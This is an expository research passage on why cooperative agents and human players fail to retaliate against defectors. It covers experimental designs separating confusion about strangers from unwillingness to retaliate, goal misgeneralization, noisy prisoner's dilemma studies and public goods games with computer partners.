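Unfamiliar states explain nearly all of the problem in Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, scores with strangers doubled, but the gap only shrank from 118 points to 71, so incompatible habits may matter there too.

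The same method could rule out one source of confusion in the orchard. The experimenter would start some of the cooperators' training games among half-stripped trees, with no defector present. If the agents then harvest competently there but still don't retaliate against a defector, confusion about the bare trees isn't the reason.

### Why a defector can't wear the mask

A cooperator needs some evidence of a theft to punish it, whereas a runner can reach the finish line without seeing the blocker. If an experimenter froze the defector's apparent position in Coins, the agent would see its coins disappear with nobody near them. Even amTFT would keep cooperating, because its debit total would stay at zero. Hiding the defector is harmless only if the agent gets evidence of the theft some other way, such as from its own score.

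What the experimenter needs is a way to change how strange the co-player is without changing what the agent can learn about its conduct. A two-by-two design does this by crossing a familiar or unfamiliar co-player with a cooperative or defecting act. In Coins, the four co-players could be built as follows:

- The familiar cooperator is the agent's training partner.
- The familiar defector has the same appearance, starting squares and way of moving, but takes any coin of the agent's colour that it happens to pass.
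- The unfamiliar cooperator has a new shape, starts in places the training partner never did and zigzags around the board, but leaves the agent's coins alone.
- The unfamiliar defector looks and moves like the unfamiliar cooperator and takes the agent's coins at the same rate as the familiar defector.

Each explanation predicts a pattern across the four cells. The top row is the positive control.

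| Explanation | Familiar cooperator | Unfamiliar cooperator | Familiar defector | Unfamiliar defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working retaliator | Cooperates | Cooperates | Retaliates | Retaliates |
| Absent willingness | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Failed detection or attribution | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Confusion about strangers | Cooperates | Plays badly | Retaliates | Plays badly, with little or no targeted retaliation |
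| Confusion about defection | Cooperates | Cooperates | Gives an untrained response | Gives an untrained response |
| Rational forbearance | Cooperates | Cooperates | Holds back if retaliating looks worse | Holds back if retaliating looks worse |

The effect of strangeness is the retaliation contrast with familiar co-players minus the contrast with unfamiliar ones. Suppose an agent punishes familiar defectors 60% of the time and familiar cooperators 5% of the time, a contrast of 55 points. It punishes unfamiliar defectors 25% of the time and unfamiliar cooperators 20% of the time, a contrast of 5 points. Strangeness then reduces the contrast by 50 points, partly because the agent punishes cooperators more often when they are strangers.

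If both contrasts are zero and the agent plays well throughout, it is unlikely to be confused by strangers. The design can't distinguish an unwilling agent from one that fails to detect the theft, because their rows are identical. Telling them apart requires another intervention, such as replacing the detector.

The familiar defector is also partly unfamiliar, because the agent has met this opponent before but has not seen it steal. The familiar cooperator should therefore sometimes do something unexpected but harmless, such as abandoning a coin of its own colour that it was about to take, so that the baseline for the retaliation contrast is equally surprising.

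Replacing a team member creates a further confound, because the team loses an ally as well as gaining an unfamiliar agent. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that making just one agent in a cooperative team act at random greatly increased the team's failure rate. In a team game, the unfamiliar cooperator must therefore do the work of the agent it replaces, or the team may struggle only because it is short-handed.

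An agent that copes well with strangers may still need a few moves to find out what kind of opponent it faces. The agent in *ConventionPlay* (2026) starts by testing whether a new partner will adopt a more rewarding convention. This raises its reward with adaptive partners but lowers it by up to about 5% with rigid ones, and at first the agent can't tell which kind it has. The test should therefore record early and late responses separately.

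An agent can also give in to an unfamiliar opponent without being confused. Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt to its opponents, then trained a new agent only against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by exploiting its adaptation, which still worked as it had learned.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can stay competent in an unfamiliar situation and still do the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

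The reward was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. But "go right" and "get the coin" led to the same behaviour in training, so both earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. The levels had already varied in other ways, but variety helps only if it makes the two goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found the same kind of failure in grid worlds after training on randomly varied environments. Methods that select training environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score were more robust.

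In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and also masked the coin by making it invisible. The original agent scored almost the same, so it hadn't been using the coin to decide where to go. Masking a defector could likewise show that a cooperator's moves don't depend on the theft, but it wouldn't show why.

By their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in the new situation:

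1. The agent has the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal.
2. Its behaviour doesn't fit that goal.
3. Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

An agent has a capability if it needs only a little extra training to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch.

One example from Shah and colleagues resembles a failure to retaliate. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could see its own negative rewards, and still moved expertly around obstacles. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count following the bad partner as goal misgeneralization and getting stuck as a loss of capability.

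### Has a cooperator learned the wrong rule?

Suppose designers wanted an agent to cooperate only with cooperators, but it learned to always cooperate. If every training partner cooperates, the two rules produce identical moves, much like "get the coin" and "go right". To apply Shah and colleagues' definition, an experimenter has to check the reward, the agent's behaviour and its capabilities.

The reward matters because the definition takes the intended goal from the scores used in training. If the agent was trained to maximise both players' total points, always cooperating may be the right rule. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, cooperating with a defector yields 5 points in total, while mutual defection yields 2. An agent trained this way that accepts exploitation is doing what its reward favours, and the designers chose the wrong reward.

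The agent's behaviour has to show that it is competently pursuing a goal. This is hard to show in the prisoner's dilemma, where a program that can only cooperate looks the same as a competent agent that always chooses to. In Coins, an agent is clearly still competent if it keeps collecting its own coins and avoiding its partner's while its partner takes coins from it. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test, which compares how well a path fits an agent pursuing some goal with how well it fits an unoptimised policy. In a simple maze, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit to an agent heading for the wrong place and 7% to one that had lost its way. They note, however, that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into this framework.

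To test capability, the experimenter briefly trains the cooperator with a defector, using a reward that makes retaliation worthwhile, and compares it with a new agent. An agent that learned to collect coins alone is a fairer comparison, because the cooperator already knows how to move and collect coins, which would give it a head start at almost anything in the game. If the cooperator learns to retaliate much faster than that agent, it probably already had some of the abilities that retaliation needs, such as keeping track of its partner.

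Of the four toy agents, the blindfolded one would still learn nothing about theft, while the pacifist and the patient agent would probably both learn quickly. The novice would have no head start over a new agent if it used a table of responses, but a neural network might let it carry over something useful from other situations.

Shah and colleagues' definition can therefore be used to judge whether an agent could easily retaliate, but not why it doesn't. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally, so an agent that wrongly believes the thefts are accidents could meet it just as well as one that places no value on punishing. Changing how often accidents happen, and letting both agents see the results, could help tell them apart, because only the mistaken agent has a reason to change its behaviour.

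## Noisy prisoner's dilemmas: when holding back is the better move

When partners sometimes defect by accident, even a purely self-interested player has a reason not to retaliate. A defection may be weak evidence of what the partner will do next, and retaliating can ruin a working partnership. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, measured how often people hold back in such a game and whether doing so benefits them.

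In a laboratory at Harvard, 384 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points so that the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment, for a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. Defecting changed neither player's score. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, for an average of about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer flipped each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew these rules and learned when the computer had flipped their own move, but they saw only the partner's final move, not the intended one.

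Fudenberg and colleagues call a player lenient if it keeps cooperating right after its partner's first defection. At ratios of 2 and above, cooperation can be an equilibrium, meaning that two players can both follow a cooperative strategy and neither would gain by switching. In those treatments people were lenient in 63% to 67% of cases, and in 77% when the error rate was 1/16. In comparable games without noise, they were lenient in 13% to 42% of cases. In the noisy game with a ratio of 1.5, where always defecting is the only equilibrium, they were lenient in 29%.

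The noiseless range combines several experiments with different payoffs. When the ratio stayed at 4 and only the noise varied, leniency was 42% with no errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. So noise made people more lenient, but quite a few were lenient even when a defection could not have been an accident.

The study has held up so far. Camerer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 published experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11. FORRT's replication atlas lists this study among the successes.

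### How much one defection reveals

Suppose a player is 95% sure that its partner means to cooperate in every round, and thinks that otherwise the partner means to defect in every round. The odds that the partner means to cooperate are then 19 to 1. With an error rate of 1/8, a partner who means to cooperate defects one time in eight, and one who means to defect does so seven times in eight. By Bayes' rule, each observed defection divides the odds by seven.

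| Defections in a row | Odds that the partner means to cooperate | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 19 to 7 | 73% |
| 2 | 19 to 49 | 28% |
| 3 | 19 to 343 | 5% |

In a noisy game, a partner that has defected once is probably still a cooperator, but one that has defected twice probably isn't. Without noise, a single defection would be enough to show that the partner isn't a cooperator.

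The 95% is realistic for this experiment. At a ratio of 4, Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 77% of players used cooperative strategies. A player who starts from that figure and sees its partner cooperate once should be 96% confident that the partner is using a cooperative strategy.

The same arithmetic may explain why people were more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, which surprised the researchers. Although a defection is stronger evidence of bad intent when errors are rarer, one observed cooperation and one observed defection cancel out at either rate. That leaves the player's estimate where it started, at the share of cooperators, which was 89% at the lower rate. The calculation is rough because it treats everyone who isn't a cooperator as a constant defector, and the leniency could itself be one reason more people cooperated.

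Treating a surprise move as a slip is called trembling-hand reasoning, after the idea that players occasionally make moves they didn't intend. After an unexpected defection, a player who reasons this way plans the rest of the game as if the partner were still following its cooperative strategy.

Trembles also make a player's response to defection matter. Two cooperators that never make errors, such as a cooperative agent and its copy in self-play, never have to respond to a defection. With errors, every sequence of moves has some chance of occurring, so a player that responds badly loses points. Errors also help the experimenter, because a pair that cooperates in every round gives no data on how either player would have responded to a defection. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* adds the same kind of noise to simulated learning agents, and describes Grim, which never forgives, as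 highly sensitive to false signals of defection.

However, independent slips can't plausibly explain a long run of defections. Ten in a row divide the odds that the partner is cooperative by 7¹⁰, or about 280 million. An agent that cooperates through ten rounds with a scripted defector must have started out extraordinarily confident in its partner, believe that errors come in runs, as the patient agent in the first section did, or be holding back for some other reason.

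### What people played and what it earned

Fudenberg and colleagues drew up 20 strategies and estimated which mixture of them best fitted people's intended moves in the last four games of each session. They then simulated how many points each strategy would earn per game against that mixture. The table shows results for seven of the strategies at the lowest and highest ratios.

| Strategy | Share, ratio 1.5 | Points, ratio 1.5 | Share, ratio 4 | Points, ratio 4 |
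| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 0% | −1.3 | 6% | 28.1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 2.4 | 7% | 29.0 |
| Defect once after two defections in a row | 5% | 1.5 | 20% | 29.7 |
| Defect twice after two defections in a row | 0% | 1.9 | 12% | 29.6 |
| Defect forever after one defection (Grim) | 14% | 3.0 | 4% | 24.0 |
| Defect forever after three bad rounds in a row | 6% | 1.8 | 11% | 29.2 |
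| Always defect | 29% | 3.7 | 23% | 21.0 |

Holding back is the better move only when there is enough future cooperation to protect. At a ratio of 4, the strategy in use that earned the most was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after a second defection. Lenient strategies also came first at ratios of 2 and 2.5. At 1.5, the best strategy was to always defect, and the people who did so earned more than the rest.

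Tit-for-two-tats, the more lenient strategy, scored only about 2% higher than ordinary tit-for-tat, and a player who never retaliated would have scored only 5% lower than the best. Training agents on their scores in a population like this one would do little to teach them to retaliate, because most of their partners already cooperate.

Leniency can also be exploited, since a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers retaliation from tit-for-two-tats. A version of tit-for-two-tats that opens with a defection would have earned slightly more than the original, but nobody seems to have played it. Lenient play therefore worked well against these opponents but might not against others.

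Many of the lenient players wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt, which suggests that they were calculating rather than simply being kind. The participants also played a dictator game, in which one person divides money with a stranger who has no say, and the more generous players were not more lenient.

Leniency also requires some memory, because an agent that sees only the last round can't tell a first defection from a second. About 65% of players in the noisy games used strategies that depend on more than the last round, compared with 28% in games without errors.

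### Revealing what the partner meant

If people hold back because they can't tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one, they should behave differently once they can. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) tested this in *It's the thought that counts* by rerunning the noisy game at ratios of 1.5 and 4 and showing each player both the partner's actual move and the intended one. In the table, leniency with revealed intentions means cooperating after the partner's first *intended* defection. The short-memory rows give the share of cooperative strategies that look back at most one round.

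| | Intentions hidden | Intentions revealed | No errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation, ratio 4 | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Leniency, ratio 4 | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| Short memory, ratio 4 | 43% | 81% | 77% |
| Cooperation, ratio 1.5 | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| Leniency, ratio 1.5 | 29% | 28% | 15% |
| Short memory, ratio 1.5 | 43% | 74% | 75% |

This is a clean test of attribution because the payoffs, the error rate and the chance of another round all stay the same. Victims could already see that their partner had defected, so the only new information is whether the partner meant to. Players who were simply unwilling to retaliate would have no use for that information, and failing to notice the defection would be a separate problem.

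People relied heavily on information about their partner's intentions. When the partner's intention and actual move differed, their next move matched the intention 82% of the time. Cooperation rose almost to the level of the game without errors, and strategies became much simpler. Rand and colleagues infer that many of the people who used longer memories in the original experiment did so to work out what their partner intended.

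Leniency changed less, falling by 11 percentage points at a ratio of 4. More than half of the players still overlooked a first defection they knew was deliberate, so doubt about the partner's intentions explains only part of their restraint. Some may have thought cooperation was worth a second try even with a partner who had just defected on purpose.

The comparison is less clean at a ratio of 1.5, because revealing intentions makes cooperation an equilibrium where it wasn't one before, so incentives change along with information. At both ratios, the comparison is also weakened because the games with hidden intentions came from the 2012 study and were run years apart from the games with revealed intentions. Only 84 people played with revealed intentions.

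A partner's account of its intentions is a poorer substitute. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players send nonbinding messages about their intended moves in a noisy game. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when the returns to cooperation were high and lowered it when the returns were low. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) give players a subtler clue in one treatment. Both players' noisy signals are identical whenever they choose the same action, so a mismatch reveals that their actions differed.

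Intentions also count for less in some settings. In a one-off game, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*, had one player split $10 by choosing among three dice, each weighted towards a selfish, a fair or a generous result. The other player could then add to or subtract from the first player's money at no cost. Of 30 people, 11 responded only to how the die fell and 14 to both the choice of die and the result, while nobody responded to the choice alone. (The other five gave the maximum reward every time.)

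The kind of retaliation available also matters. In *To Punish or to Leave*, Martin and Cushman (2015) ran a similar game with two dice. Some people could punish or reward their partner, and others could switch to a new one. Among those who could switch, 24 of 31 took account of the partner's choice of die, but only 8 took account of the result. Among those who could punish or reward, 14 of 31 took account of the choice and 14 took account of the result. An agent's sanctions are therefore an unreliable guide to when it would withdraw, so an experiment on attribution should measure the two separately.

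### When a sanction pays

Suppose a sanction costs the punisher *k* now and has a probability *q* of reforming the defector. If it works, the punisher gains *g* in every later round. The game reaches the next round with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on, and these probabilities add up to δ/(1 − δ). For a player who cares only about its own expected score, the sanction is worth its cost when

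*k* < *q* · δ · *g* / (1 − δ).

In the noisy games, δ = 7/8, so δ/(1 − δ) is 7. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, reforming a defector replaces mutual defection, worth 1 point a round, with mutual cooperation, worth 3, so *g* is 2. The right-hand side is then 14*q*, so giving up 1 point to sanction a defector is worthwhile if the sanction has more than a 1 in 14 chance of working.

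The gain *g* is how much the sanction improves on the best the agent could do without it. An agent that would otherwise keep cooperating with the defector for 0 points a round might put *g* at 3, but it could get one of those points by defecting.

A scripted defector never reforms, so *q* is 0 and any sanction that lowers the agent's own payoff is a net loss. An agent that knows its partner is scripted is right not to sanction it, and we can't infer from its restraint whether it would sanction a partner that could learn.

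The same argument doesn't justify continued cooperation. Withdrawing from a scripted defector would earn the agent one more point per round, whether or not the partner changed its behavior. The risk is that the partner may be a cooperator that defected by mistake, but this becomes less likely with each further defection. If a self-interested agent is still cooperating after ten defections, its behavior needs a different explanation, such as failed detection.

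An agent that doesn't yet know what kind of partner it has may have good reason to try a sanction. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the partner can be reformed, and that each sanction has a 50% chance of working if so. Then *q* starts at 1/4, and a sanction is worth up to 3.5 points. Each failure makes it more likely that the partner is beyond reform, so the value drops to 2.3 points for the second attempt, 1.4 for the third and 0.8 for the fourth. If the agent loses 1 point with each sanction, it should give up after three failures. Tang and colleagues' APC agent behaved similarly, punishing less as its fines failed.

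The inequality leaves out several things that matter in richer games:

- A sanction may help directly. In the apple-gathering game, removing a rival left more apples for the shooter, which is worth something even when *q* is 0.
- The target may hit back. In a pilot by Martin and Cushman, almost nobody punished a partner they would play with again, and participants said they feared retaliation. The expected damage belongs in *k*.
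- Others may share the benefit. Henrich and Boyd (2001) point out that people who punish defectors provide a public good, which cooperators who never punish can exploit.

The orchard illustrates that last problem. Suppose *q* is 0.1, *g* is 2 for each of the three cooperators and δ is 7/8. A sanction is then worth 1.4 points to the agent that carries it out and 4.2 points to the three together. If that agent loses 3 points by carrying it out, each of them does best to leave it to somebody else, although they would all be better off if they could split that loss. All three might therefore have good reasons to hold back.

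### Changing the payoffs to see if restraint follows

An agent that holds back because retaliation doesn't benefit it should start retaliating when it does. According to the inequality, changing the cost, the horizon or the partner's responsiveness can change whether retaliation is beneficial. In the table, *g* is always 2, and in the first game a self-interested agent should impose the sanction.

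| Game | *k* | *q* | δ | Expected gain | Better move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive partner | 1 | 1/4 | 7/8 | 3.5 | Sanction |
| Costlier sanction | 5 | 1/4 | 7/8 | 3.5 | Hold back |
| Shorter game | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.5 | Hold back |
| Scripted defector | 1 | 0 | 7/8 | 0 | Hold back |

An agent with rational forbearance punishes only in the first game. The pacifist and the blindfolded agent hold back in all four games, while an agent that punishes out of habit does so in all four. If an agent's punishments match the last column, it can evidently detect defections and is willing to punish them. If it never punishes, rational forbearance is an unlikely explanation, but the test can't distinguish an unwilling agent from an unable one.

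The fourth thing to change is noise, which mainly affects withdrawal. For an agent that starts 95% confident in its partner, the probability that a first defection was a slip is 86% at an error rate of 1/4, 73% at 1/8, 56% at 1/16 and zero without errors. A forbearing agent should therefore withdraw sooner from a scripted defector when there is no noise. The population of partners must stay the same across conditions, because people became more lenient at the lower error rate, possibly because their partners were more trustworthy. The experimenter also needs to record intended moves, as Fudenberg and colleagues did, because at an error rate of 1/8 even a pure pacifist appears to defect in one round in eight.

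Varying the length of the game is a poor test of withdrawal, because a longer game increases both the total loss to a persistent defector and what the agent could lose by starting a feud with a cooperator. For sanctions, the prediction is clearly that agents should use them more in longer games, because a longer future only adds to the benefit of reforming a defector.

People respond to some of these changes. *The Demand for Punishment* reports that people who are willing to pay to punish free riders still respond to the price. Their response to *q* is less straightforward. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014), 111 men could pay to reduce the earnings of a person who had kept money entrusted to them. In some games that person would never find out about the punishment, so it couldn't change their behaviour. The men still paid to punish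 those who had returned nothing, although they paid more when the target would be told. When the punishment was secret, they punished less if a computer had decided how much to return, so a dislike of unequal payoffs doesn't fully explain their behaviour.

Fudenberg and Pathak (2009), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, found no drop in punishment. Their subjects contributed to a common pool in groups that changed every round, and could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. When players found out only after ten rounds how much they had been punished, they spent slightly more on punishing others than when they found out immediately. In both experiments the punisher had little or nothing to gain from reforming the target, so self-interested players would have punished almost no one under any condition. Many people evidently value punishment for its own sake, which makes them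 a poor benchmark for what a self-interested agent should do. An agent that punishes a partner it has been told is scripted either has a similar disposition to punish or has not understood what it was told.

The tests work only if the agent can find out what has changed. A responsive defector and a scripted one play the same way until the first sanction, so an agent that never sanctions can't tell them apart. The experimenter has to tell the agent which kind it faces, or let it watch another player's sanctions succeed or fail.

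Many trained agents can't take in such information. If a frozen policy receives no input about how much sanctions reduce its own payoff or how long the game lasts, it can't adjust its behaviour to either, even if it learned in training to hold back because sanctions didn't improve its payoff. The experimenter can instead train new agents under each set of payoffs and compare them. Suppose the new agents learn to use sanctions that are effective and take little from their own payoff, but not sanctions that are useless or take a lot. The original agent's restraint was then probably suited to the game it learned in, though this wouldn't show that it weighs gains against losses while it plays.

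## Public goods games with computer partners: cooperation from confusion

A player can weigh gains against losses only if it knows what each move earns. People often don't know this, even in simple games, and their mistakes can look like kindness. Much of the evidence comes from the public goods game, in which players decide how much to put into a shared pot.

In a common version, four players get 20 tokens each. A token is worth 1 point to a player who keeps it. A token in the pot gives 0.4 points to each of the four players, including the one who put it there. The table shows your score, then the score of each other player.

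| | Others contribute everything | Others keep everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You contribute everything | you 32, others 32 | you 8, others 28 |
| You keep everything | you 44, others 24 | you 20, others 20 |

You lose 0.6 points for each token you contribute, whatever the others do, and the other three players gain 1.2 points in total. In a single round, a player who cares only about their own score should therefore contribute nothing. Yet people commonly begin by contributing about half their tokens, and contribute less as the game goes on.

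A player who contributes all 20 tokens gives up 12 points so that the others gain 24. This looks generous, but the player may not realise they are giving anything up. They may believe contributing is profitable when enough others do it. Or, as the economist John Ledyard suggested in 1995, they may not understand the choice and pick a number near the middle.

The decline in contributions is just as ambiguous. Players in this game can retaliate only by contributing less, and many researchers think contributions fall because disappointed cooperators stop supporting free riders, who keep their own tokens and profit from everyone else's. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) compare this explanation with another, that confused players gradually learn that contributing loses them money. If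 the second explanation is right, researchers can mistake players' early confusion for cooperation and their later learning for retaliation.

### Partners who gain nothing

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, made the first systematic attempt to separate kindness from confusion. His control game replaced the usual payoffs with fixed prizes by rank, and the largest, $0.95, went to whichever of the five players contributed least. Contributions couldn't raise the group's total winnings, so he counted them as confusion. He compared this game with one that had ordinary payoffs and the same information about rank. He concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood free-riding and chose to be kind.

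In the ranking game, contributing still moved other players up the ranking, so some of what Andreoni counted as confusion may have been altruism, and the unusual payoffs may have confused people further. Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, kept the ordinary payoffs but gave some students computer partners. Twenty students played in groups of four, with 50 tokens a round and a return of 0.5 per token. Another 32 each played with three computer players. The experimenters told these students that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and showed them the total before each decision. Their own contributions could neither help their partners nor influence them.

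Students contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with humans and 28.6% when playing with computers. Houser and Kurzban assume that confusion is the same in both conditions, so they attribute 28.6/52.8, or 54%, of the contributions in the human groups to confusion. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% with computers and from 62% to 51% with humans. On the same assumption, fading confusion explains the entire decline in the human groups, so none of it needs to be attributed to retaliation.

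That assumption looks doubtful. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points in the first round to 37 in the last. If the gap measures kindness, the students' kindness more than doubled in ten rounds, which seems unlikely. They may have understood the game sooner when they could see the computers' total in advance. Houser and Kurzban themselves note that the incentives may have been clearer in that condition.

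Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments: Comment*, regarded 100% of the decline as an upper bound and looked for a lower bound. They had 60 students choose a number from 0 to 20 in each of 20 rounds and told them only what they had earned. The students didn't know that the numbers were contributions to a pot, and could learn only by trial and error. Their contributions fell by 0.18 tokens a round, compared with 0.44 among people who had the full instructions. By this measure, learning accounts for 41% of the decline.

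Bayer and colleagues also checked whether each student's contributions followed those of the rest of the group. With full instructions, 32 of the 60 students showed a significant positive correlation, but only 4 did when they didn't know the rules. Blind trial and error therefore can't explain much of what looks like retaliation. A mistaken belief that matching the others earns more money still could. This experiment wouldn't have revealed that belief, because students who didn't know the rules couldn't misread them.

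Burton-Chellew and Guérin tested the two explanations by varying what 616 participants saw after each round. Contributions fell 1.7 percentage points per round faster among those who saw only their own earnings than among those who saw only what the others had contributed. Information about the others had little or no effect on the decline. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people cut their contributions mainly to get back at free riders.

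### A reply to every possible contribution

A falling average contribution can't show how a particular player would respond to a defection. The strategy method asks each player directly what they would do after every possible move by the others. In the public goods version, which Urs Fischbacher and colleagues introduced in 2001, a player enters 21 contributions, one for each average the others might contribute, from 0 to 20. Players who contribute more when their partners do are called conditional cooperators. An experimenter can calculate a retaliation contrast for withdrawal from these answers by comparing what a player gives to partners who contribute nothing with what the same player gives to partners who contribute everything.

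Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, used this method with computer partners. Participants fell into the same types as people in earlier studies with human partners, and in statistically equivalent proportions. Houser and Kurzban had attributed about half of contributions to confusion, but this result suggested that confusion might explain conditional cooperation entirely. However, the study had only 72 participants, and the people who faced human partners came from other experiments.

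In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) repeated the test with 845 people. Each person filled in the boxes once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random.

| | Human partners | Computer partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Others | 15% | 15% |
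| Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

A fair-minded person who understands the game should match what human partners contribute and give computer partners nothing. Only 7% did this, while 65% were conditional cooperators with both.

People may have copied their answers from one set of boxes to the other, but copying can't have affected the first set they filled in. In those first answers, conditional cooperators made up 74% of people who began with humans and 73% of those who began with computers. The average contribution did differ, at 7.1 tokens for humans and 6.0 for computers. Empty boxes weren't the only reason people contributed. When the experimenters filled every box with a zero in advance, 45 of 64 people still changed some zeros to give tokens to computers.

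Besides confusion, possible explanations are that people carry a habit of reciprocity into a setting where it does no good, or that they don't believe their partners are computers. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation*, by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), gives the habit explanation some support. They put one bot, labelled as either human or AI, into groups with three people and concluded that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation. In those groups, though, each person's contribution still benefited two other people.

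Burton-Chellew and colleagues answer that a habit of cooperating strong enough to carry over to computers could also carry over to strangers in a one-off experiment. In that case, contributions to human partners wouldn't show a considered preference for fairness either.

### Does passing a quiz rule out confusion?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* that choices in the game do reveal motives once people have had enough training. In their two experiments, participants had to answer ten practice questions correctly before playing. The researchers then asked them how much to contribute in a one-off game to maximise their own benefit, given that the others have put in 30. The correct answer is nothing, and only 2.5% of people in the first experiment and 4% in the second misunderstood.

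After this training, people contributed significantly more when playing with humans than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences are crucial when the partners are human. They suggest that social norms may be the main reason people contribute when playing with computers.

Two letters to the journal dispute this. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point to a second comprehension question in the second experiment, taken from the 2016 study. Players were asked whether the contribution that earns them the most in any one round depends on what the others contribute. It doesn't, but 74% got the question wrong. Contributions also showed an increasing pattern even with computer partners, which Strømland and colleagues take as another sign of confusion.

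Someone who believes that their choice influences what the others do in the same round, as if the others moved second, can pass the question about the 30 tokens and fail the other one. The question about the 30 tokens doesn't reveal that belief because it fixes the others' contributions in advance. In the game, the same belief would give a selfish player a reason to contribute.

Wang and colleagues consider the older question "not directly relevant to the misunderstanding of the game". Its wording is somewhat ambiguous, since someone asked about one round of a longer game might think of the effect on later rounds. To get a cleaner measure, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked instead about a game "played for one round only". The true share of confused players in the experiment could well lie between 4% and 74%.

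Researchers also disagree about whether people who fail the older question play differently. Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship, but with 72 participants they could easily have missed one. Strømland and colleagues cite Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström's *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments* (2017), which had 2,042 participants. About 40% of them gave a wrong answer to a question similar to the one about the 30 tokens, although they too had passed a quiz. These confused participants differed from the others in their type of play.

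In the other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (2024), Fosgaard and Wengström object that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with the usual, shorter training. Without one, Wang and colleagues can't show that the extra questions reduced confusion. Fosgaard and Wengström also recommend testing whether people know what is best for the group as well as what is best for themselves. How many people misread the game depends partly on whether the instructions describe it as giving to the pot or taking from it.

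Wang and colleagues answered both letters in *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*. They maintain that experimenters should minimise confusion, not use it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for designing an experiment, but it doesn't explain why people contribute when their partners are computers. People could still be following a social norm or misreading the payoffs.

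Instructions that improve understanding are hard to write. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that 43% of people understood both the selfish and the group-minded answer after short instructions, but only 32% did after long ones with numerical examples. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) told about half of their 93 participants that contributing nothing would maximise their own income, and explained why. These participants contributed 8.0 tokens on average and the rest contributed 9.2, but the difference wasn't significant.

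Granulo and colleagues take this as evidence against confusion. But their experiment could reliably detect only drops of about 3.8 tokens or more, and the explanation didn't significantly improve people's answers to the control questions. Either most people had already understood, or the explanation didn't help those who were confused.

### An agent that misreads the payoffs

An artificial agent could make the same kinds of mistakes. Suppose an agent sees every move correctly but acts as if each token it puts in the pot returned 1.4 points to it instead of 0.4. Playing with three scripted defectors, it contributes all 20 tokens every round and scores 8 points a round, when it could have scored 20 by keeping them. It looks extraordinarily forgiving, but by its own estimate it profits from contributing. Correcting its estimate of the payoffs would fix the mistake.

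A different misreading of the game can make an agent appear to retaliate. An agent that wrongly believes contributing is profitable only when others contribute will match cooperators' contributions and stop contributing when others defect, much like tit-for-tat. Its retaliation contrast would be large, even though it is only trying to earn more in the current round.

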